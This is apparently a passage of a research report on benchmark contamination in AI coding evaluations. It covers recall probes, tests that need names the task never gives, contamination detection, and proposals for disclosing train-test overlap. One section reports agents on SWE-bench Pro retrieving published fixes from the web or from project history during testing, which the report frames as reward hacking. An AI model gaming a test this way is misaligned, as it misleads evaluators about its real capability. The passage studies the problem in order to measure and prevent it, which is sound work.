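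Those later hunks are the control. If a model continues a share c of them near-verbatim and a share h of the benchmark hunks, the share s that it recalls is roughly

$$s = \frac{h-c}{1-c}$$

If Opus 5.5's control rate were in the same range as the other models', Opus 5.5 would have recalled about 11 to 18 percent of the benchmark hunks. The probe can't show whether it learned those hunks from the benchmark or from ordinary copies of the projects.

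Human judges found much more apparent recall on SWE-bench Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet received. For every model they evaluated, more than 65 percent of the items showed clear evidence of leakage. But the lowest grade of evidence includes naming the affected file or function, which someone who knows Django could often do from a partial description. More than 18 percent of the items reached the highest grade, recall of the patch or tests, which is harder to explain as inference.

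### When a test requires an unstated name

Exposure especially helps a model when a benchmark's tests require something the task never mentions. One Verified task asks for type hints to appear in diagrams generated by Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't give. Working code fails with an import error if its function is called something else, but a model that has seen the fix can supply the right name.

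OpenAI audited the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests enforced an implementation detail, as in the Pylint example. In another 18.8 percent, they checked behavior that the description left out. One task in the latter group describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover the three bugs that the original pull request fixed.

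The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of Verified, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet a model that scores 95.5 percent, such as Claude Mythos 5, fails only about 23 of the 500 tasks, so it passes at least about 60 of the 82. Some of those tests may be less restrictive than the reviewers thought, and a model can sometimes guess a name. It could also have passed some tasks by recalling the fix or looking it up.

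OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model implemented it. It may have learned this from Django's release notes without being trained on the benchmark. Many Django programmers would know it too, but the knowledge still let the model pass a test for which the description alone gave too little information.

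*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured how much such requirements matter on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Ding's program traced every name, path and fixed value that the tests depend on and checked whether an agent could find or infer it. In 25 of the 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that was neither stated nor inferable. Across 35 published runs, units of code with such a dependency failed 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for similar units without one. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests for that unit no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

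The agents therefore passed 19.4 percent of the affected units and 51.6 percent of the others. If the hidden name were the only difference, they would have produced the right name in about 38 percent of the cases they could otherwise have passed. That is a high rate for names that nobody should be able to infer. Recall probably explains some of it, but lucky guesses and labeling errors contribute too. About one in ten of the dependencies the program flagged was a mistake.

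Removing the affected tests didn't change the leaderboard's ranking much, but it shifted scores within repositories, where the tests had favored agents that reproduced the original names. In four other benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, and in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

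Giving models the missing names is one way to find out whether they had already learned them. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) did this on 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85 tasks without hints and 83 when given the names that the fix and its tests share. The names helped two weaker models slightly, raising DeepSeek V4 Flash from 14 to 17 and MiniMax M2.5 from 12 to 15. Only 65 of the tasks have no such names, so Luna must have solved at least 20 of the other 66 without a hint. It may have found some names in the issue or guessed them, and the experiment ran each model only once, so this isn't proof of recall. But if a hint helps other models and makes no difference to one strong model, it's worth checking that model's answers for recall.

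Names are easier to guess than arbitrary values. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) discusses a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which a model's response gave all four vocal ranges used by the hidden tests, although the instructions contained none of them. That looks like recall unless the test's author took the ranges from a standard music textbook.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. In its probes, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a second audit, this time of Pro's 731 public tasks. The top score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

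An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

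OpenAI sorted the defects into four groups: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. A model that has seen the fix has an advantage with the first three, because it can supply a hidden detail or ignore a misleading instruction. Tests that check too little can raise a model's score whether or not it has seen the fix. An audit that reports only the total number of broken tasks therefore doesn't show how much of the benchmark rewards exposure.

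*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the October revision repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, more than OpenAI's estimate. Once a task description includes everything the tests require, a model that has seen the fix no longer has the advantage of knowing a missing requirement, though it may still find the bug faster. But the repairs also make old and new scores hard to compare, because a higher score on the new version may be due to fairer tests.

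### Tasks with too little information to solve

An evaluator can look for signs of exposure by withholding information a model should need and seeing whether it succeeds anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and the project's name and asked only which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it matched any file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 identified a correct file for 76 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while no model exceeded 53 percent on issues from popular projects outside SWE-bench.

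Some issues mention the file, so the team also calculated accuracy after excluding issues that contain file paths or import statements. The table shows these results for the two best models and the average of all ten.

| Source of the issues | Issues without paths | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 365 | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 158 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
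| Newer issues, same projects | 160 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 182 | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| RefactorBench | 38 | 42% | 50% | 33% |
| C# projects | 64 | 18% | 25% | 12% |

The last two rows are poor comparisons. RefactorBench's instructions average about 15 tokens, while issues in Verified average 451, and the C# tasks involve another language and different projects. The seven popular projects, which include NumPy and pandas, are a fairer control because models have probably seen plenty of their code too.

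Liang and colleagues conclude that models memorized individual SWE-bench issues and also became biased toward the benchmark's twelve projects. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Accuracy falls mainly between older and newer issues from the same twelve projects. For o3, the drop is 20 percentage points, more than four times its standard error. The models did hardly better on newer issues from these projects than on issues from other projects, so familiarity with the twelve projects seems to have given them little advantage.

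Exposure to the old fixes is a plausible explanation, but the models may also have learned more about how the projects arranged their files at the time of the older issues. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that the study gives no uncertainty interval and that differences in repository, issue length or patch could contribute to the gap. Patches matter because a fix that changes several files gives the model more chances to name one of them. The paper also notes that people selected the issues in Verified for their clear descriptions. That can't explain much of the gap, since the models scored almost as high on the sample from the rest of SWE-bench, which didn't pass this selection.

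In a second task, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also occurred in the correct code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9 percent on Verified, 18.2 percent on newer issues and 13.9 percent on other projects. But a fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model can score well by remembering the old, faulty version. This task may therefore measure memory of the project more than memory of the fix.

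The third task gave models the code just before a change and checked whether they continued with the exact lines of the fix. The share of Verified tasks with a match ranged from 11.7 percent for o3-mini to 31.6 percent for Claude 4 Opus. The study reports this only for Verified, so there is no control group to help determine how many of the matches were short, predictable lines.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* takes the opposite approach, leaving the task solvable but disguising the project. A program rewords the issue, renames the project's files, functions and classes, changes the order of definitions and rewrites the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator passes the agent's commands to the real project, so the original tests still work.

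The disguise lowered the pass rates of four models on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. It didn't lower them on SWE-rebench issues created after the models' release, although the agents needed more steps. Because the disguise was tested on both old and new tasks, added difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the drop on Verified. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the models relied on familiar names, but not necessarily that they remembered the fixes.

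### How context changes a model's predictions

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and tokens it has memorized tend to get high probabilities. But it also gives high probabilities to simple or common text that it has never seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem with a method called Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which compares the model's predictions for a benchmark item alone with its predictions for the same item after another item from that benchmark.

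If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item shows it the usual format and vocabulary, so its predictions normally improve. If the model trained on the benchmark, it already has this information, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of the item. For an item $x_i$, let $\ell(x_i)$ be the average log-probability of its tokens and $\ell(x_i \mid c)$ the same average after the added context c. CoDeC computes

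$$\Delta_i = \ell(x_i \mid c) - \ell(x_i), \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_i < 0]$$

The score S is the share of the N items for which context makes the predictions worse. For example, an item counts toward S if context lowers its average log-probability from −0.30 to −0.42, but not if context raises it from −1.20 to −1.05.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, comparing datasets the models had trained on with datasets published after the training cutoffs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. CoDeC's overall AUC was 99.9 percent. The best older method, which compares predictability with how well the text compresses, reached 89.6 percent, and the model's average prediction error alone reached 75.7 percent.

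The error rate for a verdict depends on the threshold, and the right threshold may differ between datasets, so an AUC of 99.9 percent doesn't mean that one verdict in a thousand is wrong. For 12 of the 13 models, the AUC was 100 percent, so some threshold would have separated the test datasets perfectly. But this test was easier than judging a real benchmark. The training datasets included sections of the Pile, while the unseen ones included recent news, websites and benchmarks, so differences in the type of text may have contributed to the separation.

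A second experiment removes that difference by changing only the exposure. The team fine-tuned four models on ten datasets, one at a time, and the CoDeC score rose above 90 percent in every case. This shows that CoDeC detects heavy exposure, but a few copies of a benchmark in a large training corpus might raise the score much less.

CoDeC also can't show which items a model saw. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, scored as highly contaminated even on MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. If a developer trained a model on the public training half of APPS, which is normal practice, the test half might also get a high score. Zawalski and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of specialization, which a model can also acquire from closely related material. They say it doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data.

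CoDeC takes little computing power, since each item needs only two passes through the model and about 100 items are enough for a stable score. But it requires the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. Companies that offer a model only through an online service may not provide these, so CoDeC is most useful to outsiders for models such as Qwen3, which anyone can download but whose training data is secret. The developer of a closed model could run the test and publish the score. For a code benchmark, the report should also state whether the test scored the descriptions, the solutions or both.

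### Answers found during the test

A coding agent can also obtain a fix that it never saw in training if it has access to the web or to the project's later history while it works. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Naman Jain of the AI code editor company Cursor had an auditing agent read the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. Most of these had found it on the public web, and some in project history that came with the task.

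Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent on Pro, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points before the restrictions and trailed it by 4.5 points after them.

Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1 percent with internet access, and successful runs that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of that. Its score fell by only 14 points without access, so it could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix, though it may have recalled some fixes from training. The 14 points may slightly overstate the effect of retrieving fixes, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation.

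Training overlap can't measure whether an agent retrieves existing fixes, because that depends on what the agent can access while it works. The fix for an item with no match in the training data can still be online, even if the issue is only a month old. The same model can therefore get very different scores on the same items depending on its access, even though the overlap figure stays the same.

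Retrieval can also distort estimates of memorization. A detector that looks for resemblance to the gold patch, like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, could flag a patch copied from the web as memorized. Only the log of the run shows where the patch came from. Blocking access to solutions prevents retrieval but doesn't affect recall, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges about its own locked test environment. *Measurement-First Auditing* recommends making separate claims about whether a solution was available for training and whether the agent could reach it during the test.

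### Evidence for individual items

Some of this evidence describes single items and some describes only a benchmark as a whole.

| Evidence | Applies to | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | one item, for every model | the missing detail and the test that needs it |
| Recall probe | one item and one model | the grade, the number of attempts and the rate on fixes from after the cutoff |
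| Retrieved fix | one run | whether the agent had access and whether it used the fix |
| Naming the file from the issue | a group of items | accuracy on old and new issues |
| CoDeC | a whole benchmark | the score, the text used and scores for comparable models |

Unstated requirements belong in the benchmark's own item records, next to the similarity score, because they don't depend on the model being evaluated. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) shows how a language-model judge could label them. The judge receives the tests and the information an agent would get. It lists everything the tests require and classifies each requirement as specified, established by convention or existing code, or left open. For each open requirement, it has to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would fail the tests, which reviewers can check far more easily than a bare label.

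Recall grades and retrieval flags belong with a model's results. OpenAI probed three models on every Verified task, so it should already have about 1,500 grades that it could release without the prompts or answers. Evaluators could also measure each answer's overlap with the reference. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects from a specification, measures the share of an answer's 12-token runs that also occur in the original code. Three Claude models exceeded 50 percent on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. High overlap was far from a guarantee that a project would pass its tests, so readers shouldn't treat the number of flagged answers as a count of undeserved passes.

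A file-naming result is too weak to label a single item, because one correct guess does not prove exposure. CoDeC's values for single items are also too weak, because context can lower a model's confidence on more than half of the items even in datasets it never saw.

Item-level evidence is most useful in combination. If a model passes a clearly described task and also recalls the fix, it might have passed without exposure. If the tests require an arbitrary name that the task doesn't give, and the model supplied it without looking it up, recall is a much more likely explanation. Among tasks with such requirements, an evaluator could compare the pass rate on those whose fix the model recalled in a probe with the pass rate on the rest. A similar comparison on clearly described tasks would show whether the recalled tasks were just easier. OpenAI says exposed models are more likely to succeed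 because they have information missing from the task, and it could test this directly with its recall grades.

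## Publishing overlap figures with the score

Under the third proposal, a company that publishes a benchmark score would also publish how much the benchmark overlaps with the model's training data, just as readers expect a survey to report its sample size and margin of error. Outsiders can only infer the overlap from a closed model's behavior, but the developer can search the data.

### The case for disclosure

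In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) called for measuring contamination on each benchmark. A model exposed to a benchmark may look better than its competitors, but they worried more about research that relies on such a model, because scientists could publish false conclusions and discard true ones. They proposed a public registry of contamination cases, each naming the model, the benchmark and the evidence. They also wanted conferences to check for contamination during peer review and to flag published papers if contamination was discovered later.

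One proposal is to report the percentage of the benchmark that occurs in the training data when that data is public. For closed models, the proposed figure is the share of items that a model can reproduce after reading the items just before them in the benchmark's file. This second measure suits a benchmark that spreads as a single file, such as HumanEval. It would probably miss most exposure to SWE-bench, because a model can learn a fix from a copy of Django without being trained on the benchmark's items in order.

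Sainz and colleagues also distinguish exposure to a benchmark's source text from exposure to its answers. For repository fixes, the source text is the project's code and the answer is the gold patch, so a useful overlap figure would count only matches with the patch.

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that any developer who reports results on a public test set should release the training data, publish overlap statistics, or do both. They compare overlap statistics to the confidence intervals that statisticians report, and would let each developer choose how to measure overlap. They prefer the term "overlap" to "contamination" because overlap is not necessarily bad.

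An overlap figure is only partly like a confidence interval. Anyone can calculate the standard error of a pass rate from the score and the number of items, but calculating an overlap figure requires the training data. A standard error is also in the same units as the score, while an overlap figure is a share of the items. If a company reports that 12 percent of the items overlap, readers still don't know whether the score is too high by ten points or not at all.

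### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers met their standard. Four had public training data, which anyone could search, and the other five had published their methods and results. Three of those five (Alibaba, Apple and Writer) supplied some of the information only after the researchers contacted them.

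A developer could meet the standard without covering every benchmark, and coverage of code benchmarks was uneven. Alibaba reported overlap for 8 of its 14 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP but not LiveCodeBench. Writer searched for 27 test sets and found some overlap with 13, including HumanEval and APPS. Apple had filtered its training data against 12 of its 24 benchmarks, but not against HumanEval. Meta's analysis of Llama 3.1 covered 15 benchmarks, none of them for code.

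*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, set a stricter standard by adding overlap with test data to its criteria. To pass, a developer has to report the overlap for every capability test it publishes, along with the general method. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied that criterion to 41 releases with publicly available weights, and none passed.

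This doesn't mean that disclosure has collapsed since 2024. Llama 3.1 passed the first test and failed the second because Meta left out some benchmarks. Fourteen of the 41 releases gave outsiders enough information to obtain the training data and measure the overlap themselves, and Zhang and colleagues would probably have accepted that. Islam and Zaman also looked only at the first and largest stage of training and included no closed models, so their count doesn't cover Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

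Under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail", *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for more than an overlap figure with every coding score: the results of manual review, the unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. It also asks publishers to give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks.

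A second score on "cleaner" items has to come with the reason for leaving out the others, because "cleaner" can mean different things. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is cleaner than the original SWE-bench in that its tasks are better described, but its fixes are just as public. OpenAI's two audits also fall short of this standard. Readers can't use them to calculate a second score because, as Ganhotra points out, the company published its findings without a label for each task.

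### Two models with the same score

Suppose two companies test their models, A and B, on the same 200 programming tasks. Both models pass 140, or 70 percent. Each company searches its own training data for the closest match to each reference solution, using the same similarity measure from 0 to 100.

| Highest similarity | Model A, items | Model A, passed | Model B, items | Model B, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
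| Above 90 | 60 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 10 | 7 | 50 | 45 |
| 80 or lower | 130 | 91 | 130 | 75 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 200 | 140 |

The companies could summarize these results in several ways.

| Published figure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Share of items above 90 | 30% | 10% |
| Share of items above 80 | 35% | 35% |
| Filtered score, items at 90 or lower | 70.0% | 66.7% |
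| Filtered score, items at 80 or lower | 70.0% | 57.7% |

The share of items above a threshold is the easiest figure to publish and the least informative. A looks three times as exposed as B at a threshold of 90, but the two look the same at 80. Neither figure shows that A did no better on the similar items than on the others, while B passed 65 of its 70 similar items and little more than half of the rest.

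The distribution of highest similarities, given by the item counts in the first table, would show readers that B has many items just below 90, so the threshold matters a great deal. But the counts alone don't show how similarity relates to success.

Publishing the full and filtered scores together makes that connection. B's score drops by 12.3 points at the threshold of 80, while A's doesn't drop. The standard error of B's drop is about 1.9 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the similar items may also have been easier than the rest.

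An estimated gain tries to state how many points the exposure added. The simplest version is just the full score minus the filtered score, or 12.3 points for B. A better version uses a reference model that trained on none of the solutions. Let r be the share of similar items, p the tested model's pass rates and q those of the reference model. The estimated gain is

$$G = r\left[(p_{\text{similar}} - p_{\text{other}}) - (q_{\text{similar}} - q_{\text{other}})\right]$$

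Suppose the reference model passes 80 percent of B's similar items and 60 percent of the others. This 20-point gap suggests that the similar items were easier. B's gap is 35.2 points, so the estimate of B's gain becomes 0.35 × (35.2 − 20), or about 5 points. A may also have gained from exposure, which could have helped it do equally well on both groups if its similar items were harder than the rest.

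The estimated gain is the closest of these figures to an error bar, since it is in points of the score. It is also the hardest to calculate, because an evaluator has to find an unexposed reference model for which the same items are difficult. The first table would be the most useful thing to publish. It fits in a footnote, and readers can calculate every figure in the second table from it.

*IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, gives scores on the original benchmarks alongside scores on cleaned versions. The scores differed by at most 2.5 points on most benchmarks and rose slightly on several, and the report concludes that contamination had little effect. That conclusion is reasonable only for benchmarks where the cleaning removed a fair number of items. If it removed 5 percent of a benchmark and the score fell by 2.5 points, the model had scored about 50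 points higher on the removed items than on the rest.

### What companies publish now

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes its decontamination in unusual detail. Anthropic removed training documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer items, it removed documents whose 20-gram overlap with any benchmark exceeded 40 percent. It also removed documents that contained canary strings. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks.

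Anthropic also reports a case in which its filters failed. The model was answering a question from AIME, a mathematics competition, and reached the fraction 27903/32768. It then had to add the numerator and denominator, and wrote that the sum was 237 when it is 60,671. The correct answer to the competition question is 237. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that had survived its filters.

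This account lets a reader judge which kinds of copies the filters would catch. The first filter targets lists of questions and answers, and a gold patch isn't in that format. The second might remove a copy of SWE-bench's own data file, but if Anthropic measures overlap as a share of the training document, it would rarely remove a long Django file that contains a ten-line fix. The model scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the decontamination section doesn't mention SWE-bench and gives no overlap figure for any benchmark, so a reader can't tell how much exposure remained.

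In later announcements, labs mention memorization in footnotes. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk in April 2026 and remarked that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic wrote in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

Both remarks are useful warnings that the scores may be too high. But OpenAI doesn't identify the labs or say whether GPT-5.5 itself was affected, and "a subset" could mean five problems or a hundred. Anthropic reported much more that same month by publishing its sweep of thresholds for Mythos Preview. Ganhotra objects that the companies keep publishing headline scores even though they know enough to add footnotes to them. A vague warning is still better than none, but companies could report the number of flagged problems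 and a filtered score in only one more line.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally ended up in the training data for Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with the AI company SpaceXAI. Cursor wrote that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, its own benchmark, whose tasks come from real sessions in its code editor. It said the exact effect was unclear, so it left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the data for future models.

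The CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard includes Grok 4.5's scores of 66.7, 65.4 and 63.5 percent at three levels of effort, each with an asterisk and the same explanation. Readers learn which model had the advantage and why, but not how large it was. The size matters because the scores on the leaderboard are close together. The highest of the three ranks seventh, but if the leak added just two points to each, that score would rank about tenth without them.

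If only some of the tasks involve the leaked code, Cursor could narrow down how much the leak helped by recalculating every model's score without those tasks and publishing both rankings. If all of them do, it would need a new test. Cursor reports that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6 percent on CursorBench 4.1, but the benchmark had changed in the meantime, so the lower score doesn't measure the leak's effect.

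### Trade secrets and self-reported figures

Companies treat their training data as a trade secret, and a list of matching documents would reveal part of it. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that avoids this. An outside group publishes the test items and a program for comparing them with training data. The developer runs the program on its own computers and sends back only one overlap value per item. The outside group then combines the values and publishes the totals.

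Almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share similarity values for individual items, but not the items' identities or the matching text. These values are enough to publish the distribution of similarities but not a filtered score, because nobody outside the company can tell which values belong to items the model passed. The developer could solve this by combining the values with the pass results itself and releasing only the number of items and passes at each level of similarity, as in the table for models A and B. Those counts don't reveal the matching documents or which items matched.

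Outsiders would still have to trust that the company searched all of its data. Islam and Zaman found that none of the 27 releases with open weights but limited access to training data named an independent party with direct access to that data. A company can also misreport its training data by mistake. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic stated that it had trained only on the public training set of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It later corrected the card to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets and trained on part of the mixture. The scores now in the card come from a separate set that Anthropic did not train on.

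An auditor could test the search without seeing the data. The auditor would mix ordinary benchmark items with passages the company is known to have trained on, such as old code from Django, and send the list without saying which are which. If the search finds few of the planted passages, it covers too little of the data or isn't sensitive enough. The auditor could also include newly written items, for which any match would be a false alarm. This wouldn't stop a company determined to deceive, but it would catch many errors. Black-box tests such as recall probes can be a further check, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

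A lack of incentives may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a common procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most others did not adopt it, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives for transparency. A company that reports 20 percent overlap will look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's true figure is 40 percent. Leaderboards could reduce this disadvantage by showing "overlap not reported" next to the competitor's score, as prominently as the 20 percent figure.

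### Lenient measures and misleading numbers

A developer that has to publish an overlap figure has a reason to choose a measure that keeps it low. Zhang and colleagues describe three measures based on n-grams. Binary overlap is 1 if the benchmark item shares at least one n-gram with the training data, and 0 otherwise. Their "Jaccard overlap" is the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data, which is really a form of containment because it divides by the item's n-grams alone. Token overlap is the share of the item's tokens that belong to a matching n-gram.

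The badge-number function, `return len(badges) == len(set(badges))`, shows how far these figures can differ. Suppose the only similar code in the training data is a copy with the variable renamed, and that each name, bracket and operator is one token.

| Length of n-gram | Binary overlap | Jaccard overlap | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| 13 tokens | 0 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |

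The developers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed most often chose 13 tokens. The whole function has only 13, so changing any one of them prevents a match. A company could truthfully report no overlap for this item, even though any programmer would recognize the copy. The choice of measure also affects results for entire benchmarks, and is one reason Riddell and colleagues found so many more matches for MBPP than Zhou and colleagues did.

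*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared n-gram measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models and concluded that contamination may have a much larger effect than recent model releases reported. The paper recommends judging each measure by how it relates to the models' scores. According to a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, Meta did something similar for Llama 3.1, choosing for each benchmark the threshold that produced the largest statistically significant gain from contamination across three model sizes.

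Under Meta's rule, the threshold is always the one that looks worst for the model, which removes the temptation to choose a lenient one. This may overcorrect, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. Publishing results at several fixed thresholds avoids both problems.

A high figure can be misleading too. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, the HumanEval passages they found there included a standard definition of a prime number and a list that pairs number words with digits. For APPS, they found the phrase "The first line of the input contains a single integer n", which appears in many contest problems. Binary overlap would count all of these as exposed. They therefore also define a stricter category, "likely overlap", in which at least 80 percent of the tokens match in both the question and the answer. This eliminates most stock phrases, but it also excludes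 a GitHub file that contains the solution without the question.

The most serious risk is that a low overlap figure will persuade readers that a score is sound when it isn't. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems and said they were not contaminated, but Horace He's test of old and recent problems called that into question. Zhang and colleagues cite this case to argue for disclosure and write that overlap statistics would have made the problem clear.

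Pass rates by publication date revealed contamination in OpenAI's Codeforces results without access to the training data. A published overlap figure probably would not have. OpenAI looked for exact matches of three random 50-character pieces of each item, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that this method misses most semantic duplicates of Codeforces problems. The figure might have been close to zero, which would have made the reported score more convincing. Overlap figures should therefore come with an estimate of how many known duplicates the search would have missed.

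### Public searches and standard forms

A search of public data doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. A leaderboard could put Infini-gram mini's figure for each benchmark next to every score on that benchmark. The figure would be the same for all models, so no company would look worse for being open. But it wouldn't show how one company's training data differs from another's, which a reader needs to know to compare models A and B.

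A standard reporting form with a field for overlap would make those figures harder to leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format that combines information about a model's evaluations from many sources and rates how complete the reporting is. Contamination appears only as free text in a field for limitations and doesn't count toward the rating, so a developer could get a perfect rating without mentioning it. The paper warns of "safetywashing", in which companies present a high completeness rating as proof that the evaluation was good.

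The Transparency Index has the opposite weakness because its criterion is all or nothing. A company that reports overlap for 15 benchmarks gets the same zero as a company that reports none. A form could give credit for each benchmark separately. For model B, the entry might read: "We compared reference solutions with all training data, including fine-tuning data, by edit distance and syntax. Of the 200 items, 70 had similarity scores above 80. The model scored 70.0 percent on all items and 57.7 percent on the other 130. In a test on 100 known rewritten copies, the search found 60." This is no longer than the notes on test settings that companies already publish.

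Such an entry is accurate only while the training data stays the same. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten model families and found that later documentation often dropped details given in earlier documentation. They recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. An old overlap figure, like an old item label, still holds as a minimum if the developer has only added data.
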